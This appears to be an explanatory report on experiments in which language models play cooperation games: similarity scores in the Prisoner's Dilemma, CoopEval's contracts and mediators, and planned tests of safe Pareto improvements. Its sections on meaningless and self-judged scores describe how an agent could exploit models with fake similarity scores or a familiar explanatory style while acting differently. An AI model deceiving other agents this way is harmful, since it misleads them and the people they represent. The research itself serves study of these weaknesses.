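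In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The researchers raised the score from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and collected ten answers from each model at each step.

| Model | Response as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switch sharply from defection to full cooperation |
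| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Move gradually from defection to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Moves from defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, then falls back to 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Their written reasoning often treats the score as the probability that the other agent will make the same choice. If that probability is *b*, and the other agent otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when the score is above 50 per cent.

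The researchers tested this explanation by changing the payoffs. When they added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperated, cooperating became worth 5*b*, and the threshold fell to 20 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma now almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it did not qualitatively change the models' behaviour.

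GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that its own choice could not influence, so it defected even at 100 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether this view is right. The paper cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. Under this theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what others will do. If that trend continues, similarity may affect future models' choices more.

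The result depends on the wording and on the game. The prompt introduced the score with the words "Here is the twist", which hints that the score should matter. The researchers had dropped an earlier prompt, which just gave the percentage, because models interpreted "similar" in at least three ways. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a game with three players.

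### Scores that mean nothing

The experiments included several controls to test whether models cooperate because the score is evidence about the other agent or merely because the prompt mentions similarity.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated some of the time when the prompt merely said that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable.

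The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Seven of the sources were real benchmarks on subjects such as moral choices, personality and expert knowledge. Two were sequences of random die rolls and coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an agent will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally disregarded the random sequences, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude responded to the random sequences much as they did to any other source.

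These models are therefore easy to mislead. An agent that wants to exploit them could present a high score from a worthless test, and the experiment did not require the models to check where the score came from.

### Scores computed from real answers

The researchers also replaced the invented similarity scores with measured ones. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. In one version, a formula calculated each pair's similarity, usually from how often their answers agreed. In the second, each model judged the similarity itself after reading its counterpart's answers and explanations, without seeing its own answers. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the resulting score.

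| Basis of the score | Average payoff, score from a formula | Average payoff, score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The exam questions show how unreliable the models' own judgement of their similarity can be. The models' answers differed so much, as measured by the formula, that they almost always defected. But after reading each other's explanations, they judged themselves similar and mostly cooperated. An agent might therefore earn trust by explaining itself in a familiar style, even if it acts very differently.

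A high score also does not mean that the other agent will cooperate. Apart from the formula's scores on the exam questions, all pairs of the five models, including those with GPT-5.4 mini, scored between 62 and 99 per cent. A model that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of such a score gets 0. The highest average in any version of the experiment was 1.80, the same average that would result if the other four models always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini never did.

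### Choosing odds and drawing from them

None of these three studies tests whether a model that says it will take an action with 25% probability then takes it 25% of the time. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, each model gives a probability for each action, and in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the programs can call a random number function. Ordinary software makes the random draw in both designs, which avoids the problem of a model that cannot follow its own stated probabilities.

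The model still has to choose sensible odds, and GPT-4o often failed to. In *CoopEval*, it sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the other players did, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps a player in matching pennies, but not when one action is always best.

Randomness also makes programs harder to read. It affects 85 of the 239 programs in SPARC, and models were significantly less accurate on these. Some of the errors may be unavoidable. If the benchmark's answer comes from a single match, even a model that understands a program perfectly will sometimes be wrong. For example, a program that defects with probability 10 per cent in each round still has a 35 per cent chance of cooperating for ten rounds in a row.

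### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* compares two binding arrangements with two non-binding ones. Its four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other.

In the first binding arrangement, agents sign a contract that transfers points between them depending on their actions, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments.

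The second is a mediator that acts for anyone who delegates to it, following a published rule that depends on who else has delegated. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. This conditional commitment works much like the flexible lawyers in Kalai and colleagues' example.

Each agent designs and proposes a contract or a mediator. The agents then vote for any proposals they approve of, and the proposal with the most votes applies. The players must also accept a contract for it to take effect.

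The other two arrangements rely on future dealings. In one, the same players meet repeatedly. In the other, called reputation, players meet new partners each round and see those partners' past actions. The researchers tested reputation with and without information about whom those partners had met before.

The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved, where 0 per cent means everybody defects and 100 per cent means everybody cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which more successful models become more common.

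| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own actions only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, though defection by everyone is also an equilibrium. Their results differ because the models use some better than others. Binding arrangements did best when the population included weak players. Once those players were rare, repeated play, which binds nobody, did almost as well.

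Reputation worked badly, and the agents' responses to it are hard to explain as good strategy. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although a reputation is worth less in that case.

Contracts raised the total payoff but divided it unevenly. Gemini without reasoning got 114 per cent of what universal cooperation would have given it, because other agents paid it. Claude got 56 per cent and GPT-4o 45 per cent. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

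Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. GPT-4o and Qwen still failed to cooperate reliably when they could sign contracts, although every other arrangement solved the problem.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* compares similarity scores with these arrangements. When a formula computed the scores from moral choices or personality questions, agents achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain, slightly more than with mediators. The comparison probably favours similarity scores, because their results come from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, while the other results appear to be *CoopEval*'s averages over four games. *CoopEval* found that models do best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because it is simple and common in their training data.

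In *CoopEval*, the software enforces every contract and carries out every mediator's rule, so agents cannot break their promises. The benchmark therefore does not show whether models keep their word or can tell when others will. The agents also do not have to find out whether a commitment is genuine, because the prompt contains the rules. Each combination of models, game and arrangement ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single pairing.

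### Tests of safe Pareto improvements

Tests of how models handle safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are at an early stage. In April 2026, DiGiovanni set out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans to look for several kinds of failure:

- A model recommends or makes a commitment that could rule out an SPI later, perhaps because a user asks for it.
- It fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help.
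- It misunderstands what an SPI is, even after reading a definition.
- It rejects an SPI because of a clear mistake about the other side's incentives.
- It is too confident about questions that experts still dispute.
- It makes an important commitment without looking into SPIs first, although it has the time and the tools.

A model may have legitimate reasons to refuse an SPI, so the researchers want to count only unambiguous mistakes. They plan to start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and later to more complex simulated environments. They also plan to test whether simple help, such as material on SPIs in the prompt, improves behaviour.

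DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. This is an informal impression, and DiGiovanni doesn't name the models or report scores. DiGiovanni also thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much those failures would reveal about future systems.

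The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. It also says that a benchmark for understanding and reasoning about SPIs is being built, and that a staff shortage is slowing the work. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for the tests and invites collaborators. The Center's *Research* page, which lists its 2026 output and its plans for SPI work in 2027, gives no measured results from these tests.

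Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument for SPIs makes two assumptions about representatives, and the other experiments offer some indirect evidence on them. The first is that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action. Recent models satisfy this in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where they almost always defect. But in the similarity experiment, six of the nine models chose the dominated action, cooperation, once the similarity score was high enough. Two similar models in the Demand Game might likewise leave their armies at home without any agreement. If they did, the argument that they would play the disarmed copy the same way as the original would no longer apply.

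The second assumption is that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. The similarity experiment partly supports this, since multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 made little difference. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 had stopped cooperating at the highest similarity scores, but when the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the score, it cooperated more as the score rose, whichever benchmark was named. A model this sensitive to wording might also bargain differently when a prompt describes unarmed negotiators instead of armies. Researchers could test this by having the same model play the Demand Game and its disarmed copy many times in separate sessions, and comparing how often it demands the desert.
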